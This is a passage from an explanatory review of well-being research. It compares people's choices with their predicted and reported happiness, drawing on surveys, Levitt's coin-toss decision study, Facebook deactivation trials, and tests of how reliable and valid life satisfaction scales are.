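The weight on prestige was 2.5 when the economists used choices, so a programme with 20 more points for prestige would rank above an otherwise identical one 62 percent of the time. When they used happiness on a typical day, the weight was 0.0 and the chance was 50 percent, the same as if prestige didn't matter.

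A trade-off rate is the ratio of two weights. In the students' choices, prestige had a weight of 2.5 and social life had a weight of 1.6, so one point of prestige made up for about 1.6 points of social life. In anticipated life satisfaction, the weights were 0.7 and 2.7, so one point of prestige made up for only about 0.26 points of social life. A planner who relied on life satisfaction would think that students valued prestige, relative to social life, about a sixth as much as their own rankings implied.

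The next table gives the weights for six features. The economists divided each weight by the average size of the nine weights in its column, so a weight of 1.0 means the feature is of average importance.

| Feature | Choice | Happiness on a typical day | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Partner's view of the programme | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
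| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

No feature that counted in favour of a programme in students' choices counted against it in their anticipated well-being. But the weights differed in size. For a typical feature, the happiness weight differed from the choice weight by 99 percent of the choice weight, the life satisfaction weight by 73 percent and the ladder weight by 63 percent. Even with the best of the three measures, an economist estimating how students trade one feature against another would often be wrong by a factor of two.

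The survey's design probably doesn't explain these gaps. Students had just committed to a ranking, so they had reason to tell themselves that their top choice would also make them happiest, which would have made the gaps smaller. The results also held when the economists left out the 17 percent who said that their submitted ranking wasn't their true order of preference. However, only about 18 percent of the students the schools contacted completed the survey. Pay also hardly varies among the programmes a student applies to, so the study can't confirm with real choices that people weigh money more heavily when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

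### Why satisfaction came closer to choice than feelings did

In both studies, evaluative measures matched choice better than questions about feelings. Among the Denver patients, 11 percent of answers about life satisfaction disagreed with choice, compared with 17 percent of answers about happiness. Among the medical students, the ladder and life satisfaction were closer to choice on most features.

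One possible reason is that a residency is a few years of hard work for the sake of a career, so how students would feel on a typical day of it leaves out most of what they were choosing. Benjamin and his co-authors checked this by asking students how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it and after retirement. They combined the answers into one lifetime index, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. The weights for a typical feature were still off by 87 percent, worse than with the single question about life satisfaction. Students' vague ideas about their happiness in retirement may have made the index noisy, but a longer time span doesn't seem enough to close the gap.

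The better explanation is probably that the questions cover different things. A typical day's happiness depends on friends, stress and whether the work feels worthwhile, but not much on the prestige of the hospital or whether one's partner likes the city. Someone judging their life as a whole can count all of these. The data fit this explanation. Once the economists knew a student's satisfaction and ladder ratings, happiness during the residency added almost nothing to their prediction of the choice. Satisfaction still doesn't fully capture what the students wanted, because prestige and the partner's view mattered much less for satisfaction than for the students' choices. In separate work on indices, the same group tried to build a fuller summary by asking people to choose between many aspects of well-being.

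### How two guides can agree on options and disagree on weights

The ladder implied quite different weights from those implied by the students' choices, yet it was good at predicting which of two programmes a student preferred. The programme a student ranked higher also had the higher ladder rating in 65 percent of pairs, an equal rating in 18 percent, and a lower rating in 17 percent. Excluding ties, the ladder predicted the student's preference in 80 percent of pairs.

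An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a student's choices give prestige and lifestyle a weight of 1.0 each, while her anticipated well-being gives prestige 0.4 and lifestyle 1.0. She compares an alternative with the programme she has in mind:

| Alternative | Score by choice | Score by anticipated well-being |
|---|---|---|
| +2 prestige, +1 lifestyle | 2.0 + 1.0 = +3.0 | 0.8 + 1.0 = +1.8 |
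| +1 prestige, −2 lifestyle | 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 | 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6 |
| +2 prestige, −1 lifestyle | 2.0 − 1.0 = +1.0 | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 |

Both guides favour the alternative that is better in both prestige and lifestyle, and both reject the one that gives up a lot of lifestyle for a little prestige. They disagree only about the last one, which she would choose although she expects to be slightly less happy there. More generally, when an alternative offers her more prestige but less lifestyle, the guides conflict only if the lifestyle loss is between 0.4 and 1.0 times the prestige gain. If the differences between options were equally likely to point in every direction, the guides would agree about 87 percent of the time, even though one gives prestige two and a half times the weight the other does.

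Real options also make agreement easier. In 16 percent of the pairs, one programme was at least as good as the other on every feature, and students who rated a programme highly on one feature tended to rate it highly on others. Agreement was higher when the two programmes were further apart in a student's ranking. When the ladder didn't give a tie, it matched the ranking 78 percent of the time for a student's first and second choices, and 90 percent of the time for the first and fourth.

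High agreement on pairs of options therefore doesn't show that happiness data give the right trade-off rates. The agreement is also least reassuring where policymakers would most like to use such data. Benjamin and his co-authors give the example of cigarette taxes, which cost smokers money and may improve their health. Economists use happiness data to evaluate these taxes because smokers' choices may reflect poor self-control, but choices and happiness data can differ on exactly this kind of trade-off.

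### Evidence that most people do seek to maximise their well-being

Some researchers think that happiness reports summarise nearly everything people want. Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016), in *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being*, argue that it is odd to treat a survey score as one ingredient of a person's goals, because people work the score out only when asked, in a new calculation that may or may not use the same ingredients and weights as their goals. If U is how well someone's life meets their goals and S is their reported well-being, S tracks U when S = f(U) for some increasing f, so that both always rank options the same way. The invented student's score fails this test, because her two sets of weights put the last alternative on different sides of zero.

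They tested this by asking people whether they could think of ways to raise their happiness score. A shopper can always spend more on food by spending less on something else, but if she has already made the best use of her budget, she can't raise her satisfaction with the whole basket. In the same way, if a happiness score measures only one of people's goals, they should easily think of ways to raise it at the expense of the others, but if it measures how well all their goals are met, they should find none.

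In May 2014 Fleurbaey and Schwandt surveyed 2,632 Americans online. Each answered a question about life satisfaction, the ladder or recent feelings, then said whether they could think of changes to make now that would raise their answer. The researchers prompted them to think again with a list of areas such as health, family and work, and asked whether any changes would be easy. People who had an easy change in mind explained why they hadn't made it.

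Depending on the measure, between 65 and 78 percent could think of some change, but only 34 to 39 percent had one that was easy to make. About 12 percent of the whole sample said they hadn't made it because other goals were more important. The researchers conclude that close to 90 percent seek to maximise their reported well-being. The share putting other goals first was smallest for life satisfaction, at 10.6 percent, and largest for recent feelings, at 13.3 percent. That order agrees with Benjamin's studies, although the difference only just passed a lenient significance test.

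The headline figure is a generous estimate of how many people maximise happiness. It includes the roughly 63 percent who had no easy change in mind, and another 25 percent whom the researchers counted as having wanted to make the change but been unable to until recently. That 25 percent includes people who didn't know why they hadn't made the change, who were nearly a tenth of the whole sample. Only people with an easy change available could show whether they would give up happiness for something else, and about a third of them said that other goals came first.

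Fleurbaey and Schwandt themselves call the figure an upper bound, because the same option can be best for both a person's goals and their reported well-being even when the two weigh things differently. Suppose the invented student has three offers, which score 5 for prestige and 5 for lifestyle, 6 and 2, and 2 and 6. Her choice weights give totals of 10, 8 and 8, and her well-being weights give 7, 4.4 and 6.8. The first offer has the highest total under both sets of weights, so she would answer in the survey that nothing could raise her well-being score.

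Past decisions could also hide a conflict. Someone who gave up happiness for a career at 25 may be doing the best they can within that career at 50. Fleurbaey and Schwandt reply that such a person would probably still be making smaller sacrifices for it, such as working longer hours, and would mention them. That seems right for ambition but less so for a decision like Ruth's, because once she has bought the house, there may be no easy way to shorten her drive.

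*Would You Choose to Be Happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) reports a survey of nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between lives that were high in happiness but low in something else, such as income, physical health, family, career success or education, and lives that were the other way round. As in the other surveys, people usually but not always put happiness first. Health was by far the most important exception, with a considerable number of people choosing it over happiness. Because the lives were abstract descriptions, the answers are better evidence of what people say they value than of what they would do.

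### How far the findings fit together

Fleurbaey and Schwandt see their results as in line with Benjamin's, and in one respect they clearly are. Both the 83 percent and the near 90 percent show that people seldom knowingly turn down the option they expect to be happiest with. Both studies also found similar motives among those who do. Of the people in the online survey who put other goals first, 37 percent named their family or partner, 19 percent their job, and 19 percent their finances. Young adults were more than twice as likely to put other goals first as people over 60.

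Fleurbaey and Schwandt infer that these people are mostly giving up their own present happiness for their relatives or their own future. If so, life satisfaction could still be a good measure of how well someone's own life is going at the moment, though not of everything that person is aiming at. This is a reasonable way to reconcile much of the evidence, and it explains why the medical students' choices depended more on their partners' views than their anticipated happiness did.

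But partners don't explain the whole gap between what the medical students chose and what they expected to make them happier. Fleurbaey and Schwandt describe the gap as small and often due to partners. That fits the comparisons between pairs of programmes better than it fits the weights, which were often wrong by half or more. The weights for choice and well-being also differed among single students. Prestige had one of the largest gaps, and asking students about their happiness over their whole lives didn't remove the differences. Some students apparently wanted a prestigious programme without expecting it to make them happier at any point.

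The results therefore support using anticipated well-being to predict which of two options people will prefer, particularly if one is much better than the other and the question is about life satisfaction, but not to work out how much of one thing people would give up for another. The same problem probably affects the well-being that people report after choosing. Feelings people didn't predict could in principle cancel out the gap between well-being and choice, but Benjamin and his co-authors think this unlikely. They cite a study of student housing in which social life affected people's actual happiness more than they had predicted, and students' predictions already gave social life more weight than their choices did. Experiments that follow people after a choice can test this more directly.

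### Whether choosing less happiness is a mistake

The surveys show that people sometimes choose an option they expect to make them less happy than the alternative, but not whether they are wrong to do so. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues think they are, because people give too much weight to things that are easy to count or justify, such as salary, and too little to how the options will feel. On this view, the patients who chose $140,000 and six hours of sleep made a mistake, even though they predicted their feelings correctly.

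The respondents' explanations only weakly support this view. Only 7 percent of the Cornell students said any mismatch in their answers had been a mistake, while 23 percent thought they would regret one. When the economists asked people which option they would *want* themselves to choose, the answer differed from their predicted choice in 28 percent of cases, so poor self-control may explain some of the mismatches. But the other motives still predicted choices when the economists excluded those cases, or replaced the choices people expected to make with the ones they wanted to make. Many students explained their mismatches by saying they were giving up some happiness for their family, friends or a long-term goal.

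The two questions alone can't distinguish a respondent who chose the higher-paid job to pay for her children's education from one who chose it because the larger number drew her attention. A survey meant to guide policy should therefore also ask people why their answers differ.

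## Experiments that measure well-being after people have chosen

A forecast can't show whether a choice was good for the chooser, because the same error can affect both. Suppose Ruth had said before she moved that she would choose the house and expected to be happier in it. Her two answers would have matched, placing her among the 83 percent in Benjamin's surveys. If the drive then wore her down, both answers would have been wrong. To detect such errors, researchers have to measure how people fare after choosing and work out how they would have fared if they had chosen differently.

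*Trajectories of life satisfaction before, upon, and after divorce* (2019) followed 787 Germans who divorced and 1,629 similar people who did not. The divorcees' satisfaction fell gradually for years before the divorce, dropped suddenly in the year it happened, and then gradually rose. A researcher who compares their later satisfaction with the year of the divorce will therefore find an improvement, but one who compares it with the time of the wedding could find a decline. Neither comparison shows how these people would have felt if they had stayed married.

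Comparing people who change with people who don't has a different problem because the two groups differ from the start. Stutzer and Frey (2006) found that happier people are more likely to marry, so marriage can't fully explain why married people are more satisfied. People also adapt, so the result depends on when researchers ask. After the death of a spouse, reported satisfaction falls sharply but on average recovers within two or three years.

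### Three readings of a gap

Even a sound comparison leaves open why someone chose the option that led to lower scores. There are three main possibilities:

- **A mistake.** She misjudged how the option would feel, or acted out of habit or impulse.
- **Another goal.** She knew she would be less happy and accepted it for the sake of money, her family or something else she values.
- **A faulty measure.** She is no worse off, but the survey question missed the benefit, or she now has a stricter standard for an 8.

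These possibilities lead to different predictions. Someone who made a mistake should have forecast a higher score than she got, and should tend to choose differently once she has tried the alternative. Someone with another goal should have forecast the low score and make the same choice again. If the measure is at fault, the gap should change with the wording of the question, or other evidence, such as what her friends say about her, should contradict her score.

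### Forecasts compared with later satisfaction

Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, tested forecasts with the household survey that supplied the German commuting data. Each year between 1991 and 2004, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecasts people made just after a major event with the satisfaction they reported five years later. The question about the future didn't mention the event, so it avoided the distortion that drawing attention to an event can cause. Odermatt and Stutzer also estimated how much the event changed each person's own forecasting error, so that people who are always too hopeful didn't bias the result.

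Recently widowed people underestimated their later satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points on the scale from 0 to 10, more than twice the gap between people with the shortest and longest commutes. People who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic.

There are two ways to get such a forecast wrong. A widow may not foresee that she will get used to living alone, or she may misjudge her chance of finding a new partner. Odermatt and Stutzer write the error, meaning predicted minus actual well-being, as

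error = α[U(x, S₀) − U(x, S₅)] + (β′ − β)U(Δx, S₅) + αβ′[U(Δx, S₀) − U(Δx, S₅)].

Here x is her present situation, and Δx is a possible change in it, such as a new partner. Her tastes are S₀ now and S₅ in five years. The share of her adaptation that she fails to foresee is α. Her expected chance of the change is β′, and β is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that widowhood feels like a 4 to her now and will feel like a 6 in five years, and that she foresees half of this improvement. The first term is then 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1. She also expects a 20 percent chance of finding a new partner, which would add 1 point whenever it happened, but she doesn't find one. The second term is 0.2 and the third is zero. Her total error is −0.8, so she is too pessimistic, although her hope of a new partner offsets part of the error.

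For this reason the economists looked separately at people who were still widowed, disabled or married after five years. These people can't have been too pessimistic about their chances of a change, so any remaining pessimism among the widowed and disabled should come from adaptation they didn't foresee. The errors were similar in size and direction to those in the full sample. Unemployment was the exception in the 2015 version, but the revised version, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), attributes the errors after all four events at least partly to unforeseen adaptation. People who had married or lost a job more than once made slightly smaller errors, but the differences could have been due to chance.

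The study is good evidence that forecasts of life satisfaction go wrong in predictable directions, but only indirect evidence about choices. People don't choose to be widowed, and although newlyweds did choose to marry, being too optimistic about marriage doesn't mean they would have been better off single. Stutzer and Frey found that married people kept some gain in satisfaction.

The measure might also account for part of the error. Economists use the term "reporting function" for the rule by which a person turns an inner state into a number on a survey scale. If a newly married man predicts he will be at 9 in five years, he is using his present idea of a 9. If he later expects more from a good marriage, he might feel as he predicted and still answer 8. Researchers would count this as a forecasting error.

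### A coin toss for major decisions

Ideally, researchers would measure the effects of a choice by deciding at random who makes it. They can't order randomly chosen people to quit their jobs, but the economist Steven Levitt came close in *Heads or Tails* (2020). In January 2013, he set up a website for people who were stuck on a decision. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. The site encouraged those who got heads to make the change within two months and told those who got tails to keep things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

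Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses. He used outside raters' scores of how much each decision matters in a person's life to separate ten important decisions from the rest. The important ones included quitting a job (2,186 tosses), breaking up with a partner (1,686), moving and having a child. The less important ones included going on a diet and getting a tattoo.

Surprisingly many people followed the coin toss. After two months, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails. For important decisions, the difference was 11 points.

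People who made a change were happier than people who didn't, but this comparison suffers from the selection problem. Those who changed were younger, poorer and less likely to be married, and probably differed in ways the survey didn't cover. The coin gets around this because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt estimated the effect of a change as

effect = (H₁ − H₀) / (A₁ − A₀),

where H is average happiness, A is the share of people who made the change, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for heads and tails. For important decisions at six months, heads raised the share who changed by 0.112 and average happiness by about 0.24 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 2.15 points, which is the estimated gain for people who changed because of the coin.

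| Decisions and time since the toss | Rise in the chance of changing after heads (percentage points) | Happiness gap between people who changed and people who didn't | Estimated effect of changing because of the coin (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important, two months | 11.1 | 0.78 | 0.55 (0.50) |
| Important, six months | 11.2 | 1.01 | 2.15 (0.65) |
| Less important, two months | 36.4 | 0.21 | −0.07 (0.12) |
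| Less important, six months | 29.5 | 0.19 | −0.08 (0.19) |

In places, the published article describes the happiness scale as having seven points, but the 2016 working paper gives it as 1 to 10, which fits the average answers of about 7.

Only the six-month result for important decisions is clearly different from zero, and it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. The evidence on single decisions is much weaker. Levitt could analyse eight of the important ones separately, and only quitting a job and breaking up had significant effects at six months. The estimate for quitting is 5.2 points, which is hardly credible as an average gain on a ten-point scale. The coin raised the chance of quitting by only 7 percentage points, and the estimate divides the difference in happiness by that small number, which magnifies any chance difference. The estimates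 for giving up smoking are too imprecise to help with the argument over cigarette taxes.

#### Volunteers and missing answers

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many came to the site because they followed Levitt's work. They were willing to let a coin influence decisions such as whether to leave a partner. Levitt considers whether they were bad at making decisions and had put off obvious changes for too long. He thinks this unlikely because their happiness should then have risen clearly within two months, which it did not. This isn't fully convincing, since someone who ends a bad relationship may well be miserable for longer than that.

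He received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. Some participants never got the second survey because the study ended first, but many others didn't reply. The missing replies would be most misleading if happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails were especially likely to answer, because getting heads would then seem to improve lives even if it didn't.

Levitt could check this because about 30 percent of participants had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed. Their answers suggest that participants who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, which probably exaggerated how much the coin changed behaviour. But he found no sign of the more damaging pattern. At six months, that check used groups of 98 to 149 people, so it can't rule out a moderate bias.

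People who make a painful change might tell themselves that they are happier for it, so their own ratings could be misleading. The friends' answers also help check for this. At six months, participants who had made an important change rated themselves 1.34 points happier than those who hadn't, and the friends put the difference at 1.41. However, the friends' ratings aren't entirely independent, because a friend may have heard for months how well a new job is going.

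#### Mistakes or other goals

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. In standard theory, people who are torn between two options should on average be equally well off with either. If those who made a change because of the coin toss ended up happier, they must have been underrating the change.

This holds only if happiness is all they care about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's job gives her 5 points of happiness and 3 points' worth of security for her children, and that a new job would give her 7 and 1. Both total 8, so she is torn. If she quits because of the coin toss, she reports being 2 points happier, but staying would not have been a mistake. Benjamin's surveys suggest this could happen, since money counted for more in people's choices than in the well-being they anticipated.

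Levitt's other questions give better evidence of a mistake. People who made a change because of the coin toss were more likely to say two months later that they had decided correctly and would do the same again. A mother who regretted the lost security could have answered no. The effect on these answers was large, particularly for important decisions. But people have reasons to defend a choice they can't undo, and Levitt says he regrets not asking participants' friends these questions.

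The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. If the coin made people feel less responsible for leaving a partner, and so made leaving easier to bear, some of the gain in happiness came from the coin and not from leaving. Norma's case in the work of Bernheim and colleagues is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Levitt's study is moderately good evidence that people who are already torn about leaving a job or a partner will be happier in six months if they leave. It is weaker evidence that staying is a mistake, and no evidence about people who aren't considering a change. A longer follow-up is unlikely because Levitt thinks participants who now know the study's purpose couldn't give reliable answers.

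### Paying people to leave Facebook

The coin study did not measure how strongly people wanted each option. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did, by asking 2,743 American Facebook users for the smallest payment each would accept to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among those who would accept less than $102, the economists randomly chose some to be paid $102 to deactivate and kept the rest as a control group.

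People who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. On an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group. This would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile. They also reported feeling slightly better when asked by text message during the four weeks, but this difference could have been chance.

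The same people therefore wanted around $100 to give up something that was making them slightly less happy. Economists would normally treat the $100 as the value of a month of Facebook to a typical user, which implies that leaving without payment should make people worse off.

The price may have been partly a mistake. Users may open the app out of habit and not know how a month without it would feel. Their later behavior supports this. People who had deactivated asked for up to 14 percent less money than the control group to stay off Facebook for another four weeks, and they used it considerably less after the experiment ended. Allcott and colleagues conclude that prices of this kind may overstate what users gain.

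The other reading, which also fits the results, is that people want things from Facebook besides happiness, such as news, contact with distant relatives and not missing invitations. After a month without Facebook, people still asked for most of the original price, and a loss of 0.09 standard deviations is small enough for someone to accept knowingly. People who left also knew less about the news, a loss that questions about mood would not detect. Both readings are probably partly right. The drop in the price is a rough guide to how much of the original price reflected a mistake that a month's experience could correct, and it suggests that this was the smaller part. However, some habits may take longer than a month to break.

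The measure could also be partly wrong. People knew whether they had deactivated, and some may have expected to feel better or guessed what the economists hoped to find. Those who deactivated were also paid $102. The experiment left out users who wanted more than $102 to deactivate, so its results on well-being don't cover the people who value Facebook most.

### Newer deactivation trials

Allcott and a larger team ran a similar experiment with more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election, and published the results in 2025. People who deactivated for six weeks scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated for one week. The gain was 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are smaller than the one in 2018, and too small to support the claim that social media makes the average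 adult miserable, but the sample was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) cites another trial, which also found that Facebook increases political knowledge and reduces well-being. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the same design to AI assistants.

Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists found a further reason why a high price can accompany lower well-being. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), they asked American students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted money to leave on their own, but on average they would have paid to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. A student who stays on Instagram because her friends are there is making the best choice open to her,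 and her happiness score may be accurate, but she would be better off if she and her friends all left.

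## Tests of whether answers on happiness scales track people's lives

The coin-toss and Facebook experiments used the scores people gave afterwards to judge their decisions, so the results depend on what the scores mean. A scale is reliable if people whose lives haven't changed give much the same answer when asked again. It is valid if the answers reflect what the researcher is trying to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos whoever steps on it is reliable but not valid. Ruth's survey answers would have the same fault if she said 8 every year out of politeness.

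### Asking the same people twice

In a 2008 study, Alan Krueger and David Schkade tested reliability by interviewing 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The women rated their life satisfaction and described the previous day using the diary method. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect. Some of the women's lives will have changed in those two weeks, so these figures slightly understate how consistently people use the scales. Both interviews took place on a Thursday, so the women were probably describing similar days, which would explain why net affect was as stable as life satisfaction.

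A simple model shows what a correlation of 0.59 implies. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a stable part and random noise, and that the noise is equally large both times. The correlation between the two answers is then

r = V(stable) / (V(stable) + V(noise)),

where V is the variance across people. At 0.59, noise accounts for 41 percent of the variation in answers on any one day. If answers on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2, which is a plausible figure, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3. Two answers from the same person would then typically differ by more than a point even if nothing had happened in between. Ruth's fall from 8 to 7 is therefore very weak evidence that her own life got worse.

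Averages are much more reliable. Among 1,000 people, noise of this size would typically move the average by only 0.04 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 0.24-point gap between people with short and long commutes in Germany.

Noise also makes related things look less related than they are. In the Texas diary study, net affect and life satisfaction correlated only 0.38. Dividing by √(0.59 × 0.64) to correct for noise gives an estimate of about 0.62, which is still too low to treat the two measures as interchangeable. This correction assumes that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. If a bad mood lowers both on the same day, the true correlation is smaller.

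### Pleasant places

Nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so researchers test the validity of the answers by comparing them with something else. Oswald and Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-being*, compared the life satisfaction reported by 1.3 million Americans with an existing ranking of the states by quality of life. The ranking covered things like sunshine, parks, crime, pollution and the cost of living, according to Hamilton College, where Wu taught. It used no survey answers about feelings.

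The ranking relies on an idea, going back to Adam Smith, that unpleasant places have to offer better pay or cheaper land to keep people who can move. Economists can therefore use differences in pay and prices to estimate how pleasant people find a place. Because higher pay could hide the effect of bad surroundings on satisfaction, Oswald and Wu compared people with similar incomes and adjusted for age, education, marital status, unemployment and race.

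The states' adjusted satisfaction scores correlated 0.6 with their places in the quality-of-life ranking. New York came last on both, but Hawaii had the second-highest satisfaction and ranked only 38th for quality of life. Satisfaction differed little between states. Louisiana, the most satisfied, scored only 0.12 points above New York on a four-point scale.

This is good evidence that average satisfaction contains information about people's circumstances. It is much weaker evidence about any one person's answer, since individual quirks can cancel out in a state's average. Happiness reports and choices also agree here, because the pay and prices used in the ranking reflect where people choose to live.

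### Predicting who leaves

Another test is whether people who give low ratings go on to act as if they were unhappy. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed the same people for 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia. They compared people's ratings of their home, partner, job and health, rather than of life as a whole, with whether those people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the following year.

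They then compared two models for predicting each event, one using only the rating and the other using facts such as income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table gives the share of the variation in each event that each model explained, with the rating-only model first.

| Event in the following year | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
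| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Going to hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The single rating predicted better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. Both models also included each person's average tendency to leave, their age and the year, which account for part of every figure in the table. Still, it is impressive that one number people come up with on the spot predicted about as much as a long list of facts about them.

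Kaiser and Oswald's other analysis is more convincing. They compared each person with themselves over time, so someone who always gives generous ratings couldn't distort the result. When people rated their job or partner lower than they usually did, they were more likely to leave the next year. The pattern held in all three countries, and the chance of leaving fell fairly steadily with each extra point in the rating.

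This shows that ratings track something that matters to people, but it doesn't show exactly what. Someone who has already decided to quit may rate the job badly because of that decision. The rating might also measure how much a person wants to leave rather than how bad the job makes them feel, which would make it closer to a stated preference than to a record of feelings. Hospital visits are less open to this objection, but people often don't choose them, and a low health rating may simply reflect an illness the person already knows about.

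Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* describes similar evidence for ratings of life as a whole. In one study, people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years. Another linked life satisfaction in adolescence to higher income in adulthood. Kaiser and Oswald accept that such links show the answers aren't random, but don't think they show that the answers measure feelings. An action like leaving a job is a more direct sign that the person was dissatisfied with it.

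### Sunshine and mood

The best-known evidence against happiness questions comes from a 1983 study by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. According to *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn 2015), a research assistant telephoned students at the University of Illinois either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or on two rainy days. She asked how satisfied they were with their lives and then about their mood. Students were less satisfied on the rainy days, but only if she hadn't drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use their current mood as a clue to how their life is going, but ignore that mood once they realise the rain is to blame.

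Larger studies found that the day's weather has little or no effect on reported life satisfaction, which suggests that people's answers are more than reports of their mood that day. One study matched weather records to 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey and found an effect of roughly zero. Another, with over a million Americans, found that most weather conditions made no difference and the rest made a very small one.

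Simonsohn considered three reasons why the larger studies might have missed a real effect:

- They used ordinary days, while Schwarz and Clore chose days that should have affected mood strongly. But the original effect came from the rainy days, which fell well into a rainy spell and so were much like the days before them. The American study also looked separately at unusually sunny or cloudy days and found no larger effect.
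- People in long surveys answer many other questions first, and may have attributed their mood to those topics. But the students had also been making judgements about their friends and classes for hours before the telephone rang.
- A national sample is more varied than a group of students, which could hide an effect. In fact the answers varied slightly less in the Australian data.

He also thought the original effect was too large to believe. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while recently married and recently widowed people differed by about 1.5 points.

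Weather may still have some effect on life satisfaction. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, by Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian surveys, especially among women and people in poor health. The blog Overcoming Bias summarised a study in which people were a bit more satisfied with life on sunnier days, but rain and temperature had no effect, and the weather made no difference to how people rated their job, home or health. Small effects like these would mostly cancel out in a survey that runs all year. The discussion of light in *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a 2025 review, still cites the 1983 result without mentioning the failed replications.

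Mood could still affect the answers in other ways. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a 2016 review, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives higher but their housing lower, presumably because their housing looked worse by comparison. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, a 2024 experience-sampling study, found that people's feelings and satisfaction rose and fell together through the day. People might consult their mood when they judge their lives, or the same events might affect both.

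### The order of questions

Question order is a more serious problem. Angus Deaton, an economist, and Arthur Stone, a psychologist, found that in Gallup's polling of Americans, people on average rated their lives lower when questions about politics came first.

Question-order effects matter more than random noise because they don't average out across a large sample. If asking about politics first lowers most people's answers a little, interviewing a million people will only give a more precise estimate of the lowered average. A polling company that added such questions one January could appear to have discovered a national decline in well-being. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the questionnaire the same from year to year, and the OECD's advice to ask about life satisfaction early serves the same purpose. But a fixed order doesn't show which answer is right. Someone who has just been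 thinking about politics may be in a worse mood, or may have decided that the state of the country is part of how her life is going.

### What people have in mind when they answer

To interpret the scores, researchers therefore need to know what respondents think the question is about. After people answered standard questions about happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked them which parts of life they had considered, what period they had in mind, and whether they had counted other people's well-being. A researcher who treats a score as a measure of one person's present well-being will misread it if the person was thinking about her children or the next ten years.

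Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, used a slower method. They interviewed about 100 people in the United Kingdom for between 30 and 60 minutes each, asking them to think aloud as they answered and then questioning them about their reasoning. Before the interviews they had written down a formula for the reporting function, and they used it to decide what to ask:

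r = ξ(l*; l).

Here l is the range of lives a person can imagine having, ranked from least to most satisfying, l* is the life she has, and ξ is the rule that turns the place of l* in that range into a number r. To answer, Ruth has to decide which parts of life count, such as her house, her father or the state of the country. She then has to weigh them to judge where her life falls among the lives she can imagine, and match that place to a number from 0 to 10. Two people with the same life could give different numbers if they differed at any of these steps.

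The interviews supported earlier evidence that the scales work to some extent, but they revealed systematic problems. Many people never used the top of the scale. Older people were more likely to answer about how their life had gone than about how it was going now. People rarely described the steps between the numbers as equal, and major shocks seemed to change what the numbers meant to them.

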